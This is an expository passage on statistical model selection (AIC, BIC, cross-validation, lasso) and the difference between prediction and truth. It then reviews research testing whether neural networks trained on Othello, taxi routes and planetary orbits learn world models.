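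The remedy, adding the squared chance of heads as a second feature, confirms this. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues estimate that square from the same tosses, using a formula that includes the number of tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the learner's belief has a standard deviation of 0.0158, almost identical to the Bayesian's. Without any new data, the formula restores the information about sampling error that Bayes' rule would have used from the start.

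Feature matching does make sense for some problems. Suppose each toss uses a new coin from a large bag, and the learner wants to know how the coins differ. She would see an even split between heads and tails if every coin were fair, but also if half of them always landed heads and the rest always tails. Endless tosses would reveal only the average chance of heads, and the Bayesian could not learn more from them either. In this case the data limit what can be learned, as they do for the teacher who sees only home tests and the pollster who asks only about the north.

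In their discussion, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues acknowledge that their learner doesn't use the true likelihood, the probability of the data in each world, whereas the 2022 paper did, and its posterior converges under the usual conditions. They suggest combining the two approaches by treating features as the data and updating with the true likelihood. For the coin, this would be ordinary Bayesian learning. Their general statement that full knowledge is impossible with too few features therefore holds only when the features merge worlds that the learner wants to separate. When the features separate every world, as the chance of heads does, the obstacle is the learner's rule for updating.

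### Knowledge without a true world in the model

A sceptic can reply that consistency is irrelevant, because no model ever contains the true world. Real coins wear down, and real tosses are not perfectly independent. The statistician George Box remarked that all models are wrong but some are useful. Taken strictly, this means that K2 fails for every learner, because she gives no probability to worlds near the truth, and that nobody ever comes to know anything.

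Díaz-Pachón and colleagues suggest replacing the true world with the closest one the model allows. With enough data and features, beliefs would then concentrate on that closest world. They also mention tests of whether the model fits at all, which would have shown immediately that it didn't fit the alternating coin.

The stand-in sometimes describes a real fact. For the alternating coin, the closest allowed world gives heads a chance of one half, which is the coin's actual long-run share of heads. The observer can fairly be said to know this share but not the order of heads and tails. A physicist who leaves air resistance out of a model of a pendulum has also excluded the true world, but she can still know the time of a swing to within a hundredth of a second. On this view, knowledge covers the questions on which the closest world and the true one nearly agree, and anyone claiming knowledge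 should specify those questions and the error allowed.

The closest world can depend on which data the learner collects. Suppose one quantity is exactly the square of another, and she fits a straight line to it. The best line has a slope of 1 if her data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. She could collect data from the first range forever and become certain of the first line, which is never wrong by more than 0.17 in that range but is wrong by 0.92 at 1.5.

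## Choosing between models by prediction or by truth

Someone who fits a straight line to data that follow a quadratic curve could do better with a parabola, but she needs a rule for choosing between the two models. She can't just choose the one that fits better. A line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best line, even when the truth is a line. Statisticians have several ways to correct for this advantage. Some are designed to forecast well and others to identify the true model, and these aims can favour different models.

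### Penalties for extra parameters

The two best-known rules are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each gives every model a score, and the researcher picks the model with the lowest:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ell + 2d \qquad\qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ell + d\ln n$$

Here $\ell$ is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data at its best-fitting parameter values, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $n$ is the number of observations.

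Hirotugu Akaike derived AIC in 1973 as an estimate of how well a fitted model will predict new data. A model fits the data used to set its parameters better than it will fit new data, because the parameters fit the noise in that data as well as the pattern. Under standard conditions, this inflates the log-likelihood $\ell$ by about one unit per parameter, and the term $2d$ corrects for it.

BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison. If all the models start out equally probable, the most probable one after seeing the data is the one that gave the data the highest probability on average over its prior. After $n$ observations, only parameter values within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best ones still fit well, so each extra parameter divides that average by roughly $\sqrt{n}$. In the BIC score, this becomes a penalty of $\ln n$ per parameter (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018, *Model Selection Techniques*).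 With 1,000 observations, AIC favours adding a parameter if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as probable, while BIC does so only if it makes them more than 32 times as probable.

Cross-validation compares models without a formula for complexity. The researcher holds back some observations, fits each model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the ones she held back. In the leave-one-out version, she holds back each observation in turn and averages the errors. In large samples, this version usually leads to the same choice as AIC.

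### One useless parameter

Suppose a researcher predicts the wheat yields of fields from their rainfall, and wonders whether to add the phase of the moon at sowing, which has no effect. Adding it still raises $2\ell$ by a random amount, which in large samples is distributed as a squared standard normal variable. That amount exceeds 2 with probability 0.157, so under AIC she wrongly keeps the moon's phase about one time in six, whether she has a thousand fields or a million. Under BIC the amount has to exceed $\ln n$, so the chance of this mistake is 0.032 with 100 fields, 0.009 with 1,000 and 0.0002 with a million. BIC, unlike AIC, is therefore consistent in its choice of model.

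Mistakenly including a lunar term hardly affects her forecasts. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the yields and $n$ is the number of fields, estimating one useless coefficient adds an average of $\sigma^2/n$ to the squared error of a forecast. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 fields, the average squared error rises from 1 to 1.001, ignoring the error from estimating the other coefficients. Detecting that difference would take an enormous number of new harvests, even though only one of the two models includes a lunar influence on wheat.

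### Holding data back

The same difficulty affects cross-validation. Shao (1993), in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, proved that the leave-one-out method doesn't reliably find the best linear model in a set, however much data there is. The blog post *More limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations* (2020) explains why this happens when two models differ only by a useless predictor. As the data grow, the difference in the models' predictive performance shrinks, but the uncertainty about that difference stays about as large as the difference itself.

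Shao's remedy was to hold back nearly all the data for checking, with the share held back approaching 100 per cent as the sample grows. He called this "somewhat shocking", since it is the opposite of leaving out one observation. It works because a useless parameter adds more prediction error when a model is fitted to few observations, and a large validation set measures the added error precisely.

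Ding and colleagues give a formula for this. In large samples, holding back a share $s$ of the data, over many random splits, acts like a penalty of $1 + 1/(1-s)$ per parameter, compared with 2 for AIC. If the researcher holds back a tenth of the fields, she keeps the moon about 15 per cent of the time. That falls to 8 per cent if she holds back half, and to 0.1 per cent if she holds back nine tenths.

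More data can make the choice worse. Ding and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on two variables, then used cross-validation to choose between the correct model and one that added a useless third variable. With 20 observations for fitting and 80 for checking, they picked the correct model 98.3 per cent of the time, but with 220 and 280, the rate fell to 92.5 per cent. The extra data had improved both models and made them harder to tell apart. This problem is specific to closely matched models of this kind. According to *Consistency of Cross Validation* (2008), splitting the data evenly between fitting and checking can be enough when at least one of the competing methods learns more slowly, as methods that assume no fixed formula do.

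When there are hundreds of possible variables, researchers often use the lasso, which fits all the coefficients at once with a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. A large enough penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso selects variables as it fits the model. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, showed that the penalty that gives the best predictions, which cross-validation estimates, can select the wrong variables. In their example, only one variable is related to the outcome, and the number of irrelevant variables grows with the sample size. With that penalty, the probability of selecting the wrong set of variables tends to 1 as the sample grows.

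A lasso tuned for prediction fails to select the right variables because the same penalty both excludes variables and shrinks the coefficients of those it keeps. A penalty heavy enough to exclude every irrelevant variable also shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones too far, which makes the forecasts worse. The penalty that forecasts best is lighter, so it lets in some irrelevant variables with small coefficients. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that a heavier penalty finds the right variables, under certain conditions on how the variables are related. A lasso model tuned for prediction is therefore poor evidence about which variables matter, even if it forecasts well.

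### Yang's theorem

In this example, BIC removes the useless parameter without increasing forecast error. It can increase the error when a coefficient is small but not zero. The table gives results for 1,000 fields, a noise variance of 1, and an extra variable with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to rainfall. The added error is the average increase in squared forecast error, in thousandths, from estimating the extra coefficient or leaving it out.

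| True coefficient | Kept under AIC (per cent) | Kept under BIC (per cent) | Added error under AIC | Added error under BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.08 | 87 | 46 | 1.48 | 3.95 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A coefficient near 0.08 is about the worst case for BIC at this sample size, because it is large enough to matter for forecasts but BIC still discards it more often than not. Under AIC, the added error never exceeds about $1.65/n$ for any coefficient or sample size. Under BIC, the worst case is about $4/n$ with 1,000 fields and $7.7/n$ with a million, and the multiple of $1/n$ keeps growing with the sample.

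Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no rule for choosing between regression models can both consistently select the true model and achieve the best possible minimax rate. A rule's minimax rate is how fast its error shrinks in the worst case over all the functions that might be true. AIC achieves the best rate, but averaging the models in proportion to their Bayesian probabilities cannot. A consistent rule must require more and more evidence as the sample grows so that it eventually excludes every useless variable, but some real coefficients will always be just too small to provide that evidence. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) finds the same conflict in deciding how many groups a population contains.

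How much this matters depends on whether one cares about the worst case. The coefficient that is worst for BIC shrinks as the sample grows, from about 0.08 with 1,000 fields to about 0.003 with a million. The true coefficient is fixed, so if it isn't zero, BIC keeps it once the sample is large enough. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) shows that a method can be consistent and achieve the best worst-case rate if the researcher rules out certain parameter values, but she would need a reason to think the true value isn't among them.

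Whether AIC or BIC predicts better depends on the process that generated the data and on the number of observations, so the slogan that AIC is for prediction and BIC is for truth is too simple. Ding and colleagues simulated series of 500 numbers and tried to predict each number from the ones before it. They measured efficiency, the smallest avoidable error that any candidate model achieved divided by the avoidable error of the chosen model. When each number depended on the previous three, BIC had an efficiency of 0.99 and AIC only 0.78, so the rule designed to find the true model also gave the better forecasts. When each number depended on the whole past, no candidate was true, and AIC scored 0.77 and BIC 0.56. AIC also did better, by 0.71 to 0.55, when each number depended on the previous ten. The true model was then among the candidates, but 500 observations were too few to estimate it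 well.

The researcher usually doesn't know which of these situations she is in. Ding and colleagues describe a compromise called the bridge criterion, which penalises small models about as heavily as BIC does but eases the penalty if the data keep favouring larger ones. It scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 in the three simulations. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) describes forecasts that can switch from a simple model to a complex one as data accumulate, which in some cases gives much of the benefit of both rules. Neither method contradicts Yang's theorem, which concerns a stricter combination of properties.

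### A false model that predicts better

A wrong model can even forecast better than the true one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes modelling that tests a causal theory from modelling that forecasts new cases, and argues that researchers in many fields confuse them. The average squared error of a forecast has three parts: the noise, the square of the model's bias, and the variance that comes from estimating its parameters from a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, but a forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept a biased model if it reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias.

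Suppose the temperature of a field really does affect its yield, with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1. Let $v$ be the variance in temperature left over once rainfall has accounted for what it can. Leaving temperature out adds a bias that costs $\beta^2 v$ on average, while estimating its coefficient costs $\sigma^2/n$. The model without temperature therefore predicts better when

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} > \beta^2 v$$

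With a noise variance of 1 and a leftover variance of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.005, so dropping a real cause improves the forecasts whenever there are fewer than 200 fields. With 100 fields, estimating the coefficient adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, while omitting it adds 0.005. Dropping the cause therefore reduces the error by half of one per cent of the noise variance. Dropping twenty such causes, all unrelated to one another, would reduce it by about a tenth of the noise variance. Noisier data, weaker effects and more closely related predictors all raise the sample size the true model needs to forecast better.

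A larger sample reverses the result because it reduces the variance but not the bias. The same reversal occurs in the farmer's estimate of what irrigation would do. If rainfall and temperature each have a variance of 1, leaving out temperature biases the rainfall coefficient by about 0.07. With 100 fields, the smaller model still gives the more accurate coefficient on average. With 10,000, its typical error is 0.07, compared with 0.014 for the true model, and adding more fields would not remove the bias.

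This example also shows a problem with using BIC to find causes. AIC keeps temperature at least half the time once there are about 400 fields, but BIC needs about 1,460. With 500 fields, AIC finds the true model 57 per cent of the time and BIC 18 per cent. *Sensitivity and specificity of information criteria* (Dziak, Coffman and colleagues, 2019) compares the rules to medical tests. A test that rarely gives a false alarm also misses more real cases, and BIC's advantage in finding the true model is guaranteed only in samples large enough to make such misses rare.

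Shmueli's examples show how much predictive and explanatory modelling can differ. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10 per cent improvement in its predictions of how customers would rate films. A leading team found that its well-tuned models improved when it added a record of which films each customer had chosen to rate, but not when it added information about actors and directors. A researcher who wanted to explain people's taste in films could hardly leave out the films' features. Shmueli recommends that scientists report both a model's predictive accuracy and its relation to causal theory, since a model that does well on one may not do well on the other.

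### Whether science should aim at prediction

If a false model can predict better than a true one, scientists have to decide whether its falsity matters. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defend predictive accuracy as a scientific aim in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). Philosophers had traditionally held that data alone can't determine the form of a curve, so a preference for simple curves must come from somewhere else, such as a belief that nature is simple. Forster and Sober reply that Akaike's result gives a reason to prefer simpler curves without assuming that nature is simple. A complex family of curves will follow the noise more closely, and scientists can estimate from the data how much this reduces predictive accuracy.

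They also argue that scientists can't be aiming at truth when they prefer a simple family. Every straight line is a parabola with a squared term of zero, so the truth is no more likely to be a line than a parabola. A scientist who always chose the family most likely to contain the truth would therefore never choose lines over parabolas. A Bayesian can answer by comparing lines only with parabolas whose squared term isn't zero, because lines can then be more probable. This answer is sound, but she must give a positive probability to an effect of exactly zero. That is plausible for the moon's effect on wheat, but much less plausible for the effect of temperature.

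Forster and Sober raised a difficulty for their own position. Suppose the researcher fits a cubic curve, which has four coefficients, and then defines a new model containing only that curve. The new model fits just as well as the cubic family but has no adjustable coefficients, so its AIC is lower by eight. Nobody should expect it to predict any better, since it is the same curve. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* proposes comparing only models that a scientist had a positive reason to consider before seeing the data. This is sensible, but it requires some of the background judgement that Akaike's result seemed to make unnecessary.

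Those who seek the true model also object that AIC estimates accuracy on new data from the same source, whereas a scientist often wants to know what would happen if something changed. This is a good reason to want the truth, but not to prefer BIC. The two causal graphs of exercise and sleep, for example, have the same number of parameters and fit the survey equally well, so they tie on both criteria.

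The case for BIC as a way to find the true model can also fail when every candidate is false. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models that fit almost equally well however much data there are. BIC is then practically certain to choose the smaller model, although the larger one predicts better. Ding and colleagues answer the objection that all models are wrong by arguing that a stable, simple model often serves well enough as the "true" one. Their defence depends on the model staying the same as data accumulate, which a researcher can check.

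### What to use for which purpose

AIC or leave-one-out cross-validation is usually the safer choice for forecasting more cases of the same kind, because it limits the worst-case forecasting error. If several models forecast about equally well, it doesn't matter much which one the researcher uses, as long as she doesn't conclude that the chosen model's variables are the true ones. If she suspects that a small model is nearly true, BIC may forecast better, and if she can't tell, a compromise such as the bridge criterion is suitable.

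When the goal is to decide which variables matter, BIC or a heavier lasso penalty protects better against false leads. Ding and colleagues give the example of medical researchers who must choose genes for costly follow-up experiments. AIC might select several genes that slightly improve prediction but that a later study could not confirm. The researchers should also check whether small changes in the data change which genes are selected, since selection from thousands of candidates is often unstable. If missing a real gene would be worse than pursuing a false one, a lighter penalty makes more sense. Cheng and Sterner (2024), in *Error Statistics Using the Akaike and Bayesian Information Criteria*, note that biologists often use both criteria to choose between hypotheses, even though neither lets them directly set an acceptable false-positive rate.

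To estimate the effect of an action, the researcher should choose variables based on what she knows about causes rather than on either score. Shmueli notes that medical researchers often include smoking as a variable in models of health even if its coefficient isn't statistically significant. If the data can't distinguish between the possible causes, the researcher needs different data, such as yields after irrigating randomly chosen fields.

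## Testing a trained network for the structure behind its data

With a regression model, a researcher can ask whether the coefficient for temperature is close to the true one. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and none of them stands for temperature or any other identifiable quantity. To find out whether a network has captured the process behind its data, researchers have to propose what that process is and then design a test for it.

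In most of these experiments, the proposed world is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For a board game, the states are the possible positions, and the rules determine which moves are legal and how each one changes the position. A network has a world model if a structure inside it, or one that a tester can recover from its behaviour, matches those states and rules.

A high rate of legal predictions is weak evidence that a network has learned the structure behind its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random without tracking the board still picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

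Researchers have developed three more demanding tests. A probe looks for the states in the network's internal calculations. A coherence test compares the network's predictions after different histories that lead to the same state. An inductive bias probe trains the network a little further on small new datasets and examines its predictions for inputs outside those datasets. These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

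### Reading a board from a network's activations

A probe is a small separate program trained to work out some fact from a network's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on a network that had learned Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on lists of moves to predict the next move, without giving it the board or the rules.

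After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at best on the trained network, and about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained one. The untrained network is an important control because it also carries traces of the moves, from which a powerful probe might work out the board by itself.

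An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network was using a record of the board.

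A probe's result also depends on how the tester describes the states. Neel Nanda and two colleagues reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe works well on the same kind of network if its categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty". Black discs belong to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to look for opposite patterns on alternate turns. A tester who tried only the "black" probe could have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and matched their activations to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples.

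### Histories that lead to the same place

Vafa and colleagues' coherence test uses only a network's predictions. In a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, what a traveller can do next depends on where she is, not how she got there. A network that has learned such a world should therefore predict the same possible continuations for two routes that end at the same corner, which Vafa and colleagues call compression. It should predict some different continuations for routes that end at different corners, which they call distinction. A network that fails at distinction has merged different states, and one that fails at compression has split a single state in two.

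They applied the test to transformers trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each journey consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers started from records of real rides but generated the routes themselves, as shortest paths, as shortest paths with the street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and as random walks.

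| Per cent | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction (share of real differences found) | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid journeys, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid journeys, 1 per cent of turns replaced | 69 | 52 | 99 |
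| Valid journeys, 10 per cent of turns replaced | 8 | 3 | 100 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. For the last two rows, the researchers replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time without detours, but rarely recovered from several of them. The network trained on random walks coped well until the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns, which cut its valid journeys to 74 per cent.

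The compression test is strict. After one route, the tester samples 30 continuations in which the network gives every turn a probability of at least 1 per cent. The pair of routes fails if, after the other route, the network gives any turn in any of those continuations a probability below 1 per cent. If continuations failed independently and at the same rate, a failure rate of 2.3 per cent per continuation would fail half the pairs. A compression score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the network's map is wrong.

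Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the network's output. They had the random-walk network generate 6,400 journeys between random pairs of intersections, then looked for a set of streets that would make those journeys possible, using real streets wherever they could. Some of the resulting streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers also reconstructed a map from correct journeys with random errors added at the network's own error rate, and this map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network's errors were not just random mistakes in following a correct map.

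On the same test, the Othello network trained on random games scored 98 per cent for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. When a tenth of the moves were replaced by random legal ones, 97 per cent of the first network's games remained valid, compared with 5 per cent of the second's. The championship network had less training data, about 112,000 games, and less variety, because all the players were trying to win. The comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

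### A map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree with the conclusion about the random-walk network. They examined its activations and found an accurate map of Manhattan. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded there and subtracted the overall average. They could identify the taxi's position from the resulting patterns at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

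To test whether the network used the patterns, they edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position. They picked two intersections, each one turn from the destination but requiring different turns. With the taxi at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activations and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so 8 per cent of the time when they used a random intersection's pattern.

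The network's activations also encoded the streets, though less clearly. When the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77 per cent of streets. A linear probe on the activations also predicted the next intersection correctly for 89 per cent of legal turns at intersections it had not seen in training.

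Beckmann and colleagues traced the bad routes to the network losing track of its position. The network stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. The journeys that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map typically started 32 turns from the destination, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long journey, the signal for the current position can weaken until the pattern for another intersection becomes the strongest. The network may then predict a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's real one. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the test, the network made this kind of illegal turn in 8.5 per cent of journeys.

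They also question whether compression measures what it appears to measure. They examined 146 pairs of routes in which both routes ended at the same intersection. That intersection could be identified correctly from the network's activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they moved the destination further away and kept the routes the same, compression fell from 98 per cent to 17 per cent. In these cases, the network's activations reflected that the routes met, but the network could not reliably complete the long journey that followed.

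As a final check, the researchers added the correct position's pattern to the activations after every turn. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the share of successful journeys under severe detours from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 52 to 69 per cent. The repair removed about two thirds of the failures on ordinary journeys, but only about a quarter of those under detours and a third of the compression failures. It also requires knowing the taxi's true position.

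In the two networks trained on shortest paths, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections by the same method, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict on those networks stands. Yet Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the taxi's position in more than 90 per cent of examples from such networks. The two teams used different probes, and one counted intersections while the other counted examples. A single probe score is little evidence of whether a network contains a map unless we also know which probe was used and what was counted.

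### Forces on planets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later studied planets instead of streets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The researchers asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did could also apply what it had learned to other problems, as Newton did.

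The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The planets were so light that the researchers left out their pull on one another. A transformer with 109 million weights received the planets' positions, recorded either every week or every six months, and learned to predict the next ones. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a symbol, like a word in a language model's vocabulary. The training data came to 20 billion symbols.

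On new solar systems, the network's forecasts accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

In Newton's theory, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. To test whether the network generalised from this state, the researchers used the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way instead of another. The procedure had five steps:

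1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the answer is a different simple function of the Newtonian state.
2. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their answers.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the copies' answers are.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

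The measure of similarity in the fourth step is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,E_D\!\left[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right]$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two inputs, $\hat m_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$, and the average runs over all the datasets. The measure is zero if every copy gives both inputs the same answer, and negative otherwise. A network that generalised from the Newtonian state would, like the oracle, treat two orbits alike when their states were similar. This one often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

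The researchers checked only whether the network generalised according to the structure behind its data, not whether the copies' answers were correct, because a hundred examples may be too few to determine the function. They found the same weakness in an easier version with only two bodies, where each copy had to fill in the gaps in orbits it had partly seen.

They also tested the network for one function of the state, the force on each planet. They trained it further on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the remaining forces badly. They then trained it on force strengths from about 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies.

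| Source of the predictions | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \big/ \left(\frac{1}{r} + m_2\right)$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. Each formula gives the force up to a constant factor. Three of the five don't include distance. The same search program found Newton's law in every galaxy when it used predictions from an oracle that based them on the true state, so the data and the search were good enough to find the law.

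Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, but the formulas are not enough to show this. According to the study's appendix, each galaxy is a random sample of 1,000 predictions from the same trained network. If those predictions have no simple pattern, a formula search could return a different odd formula each time, even if the network always used the same complicated method. It is safer to conclude that the network's force predictions follow no simple law.

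The researchers also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello. Training on Othello games made a transformer no better at giving the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board, and worse at giving different answers for different boards. Yet when they then trained it to identify which player had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer without the earlier training on Othello games. Across the five types of trained network they compared, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, but a low score doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the board.

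### How the length of the history changes what a network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed to learn Newton's forces and identified three inductive biases that it lacked.

The first is spatial smoothness. Each of the 7,000 bins starts out as an unrelated symbol, so a network has to learn that neighbouring bins represent neighbouring places. In the orbit network, the best linear fit from the symbols' representations to their true coordinates explained only about 86 per cent of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. A network can't calculate distances accurately from such a map, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

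This made the network's forecasts unstable. When it used its own predictions as input for the next ones, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it made better forecasts than networks that used bins.

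Even then, it did not learn Newton's forces precisely until they added temporal locality, by allowing it to see only the two latest positions. If $\vec r_t$ is a planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, Newton's law implies that

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

in units where the sun's pull has a strength of 1. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third is the effect of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something close to the third term, because it has too little of the orbit to fit a curve.

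In the network given two positions, linear probes explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force, but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse. In the network given 100 positions, they explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the force and 99.8 per cent for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

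Poor accuracy therefore didn't cause the earlier failure. The original orbit network already made excellent forecasts, and in the new experiments the more accurate network represented the forces less precisely. The researchers obtained Newton's forces by restricting the network's input, which made its forecasts somewhat less accurate. The Keplerian network describes its data correctly, since a planet under Newton's law follows an ellipse around a fixed sun, but it may be less reliable for planning a rocket burn.

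In their reply, Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original study, the sun's mass varied by up to a factor of ten. Two positions aren't enough to work out that mass, because they give the planet's speed but not how quickly its path bends. Liu and colleagues also used probes to look for forces, and did not test how their networks would extend a small set of force measurements. Their result shows that a transformer can represent Newton's forces in a simpler problem, but not that it would pass the original test.

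The best number of past observations to give a network depends on how many are needed to determine the state. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) consider a point moving around a circle while an observer sees only its horizontal coordinate. One observation doesn't show whether the point is in the upper or the lower half, but two exact observations determine its whole future. In an experiment with some noise, the squared error of predictions 16 steps ahead was 0.78 for a network given only the latest observation and 0.06 for one given the last eight.

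They also show that a perfect one-step forecast can go wrong over two steps. Suppose each new value is the square of the last one plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the best forecast of the next value is 0. Feeding that forecast back in gives 0 for the step after, but the true average is 1 because the second step squares the noise from the first.

### Networks with the same accuracy

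Some networks learn more about a world than their training task requires. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict the steps of a random walker on a grid that must reach a set destination in exactly 20 steps. In one version, the researchers placed obstacles so that the walker's next step had the same probabilities at three different positions. A network that only has to predict the next step could treat these positions as the same, but the transformers distinguished between them.

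Using linear probes, the researchers recovered the walker's average displacement per step and the logarithm of the time from the network's activations. This showed that the activations contained that information, but it could have been a small part of what they contained. The researchers therefore also did the reverse and predicted the activations from those three numbers. The predictions explained 86 to 99 per cent of the variation at one stage of the network, so the activations there contained little else.

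The transformers reached this stage by averaging the moves so far. For example, if the walker goes right, right and up, the average move is two thirds of a step right and one third of a step up. Multiplying this average by the number of steps gives her position. Transformers can compute averages easily, so the extra detail about her position may come more from the network's design than from any pressure to find the truth. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time. These predicted just as well, and probes could recover the position from them too, but the networks mixed it with other information. As with the image classifiers that arranged the same ten classes differently, equally accurate networks had different internal representations.

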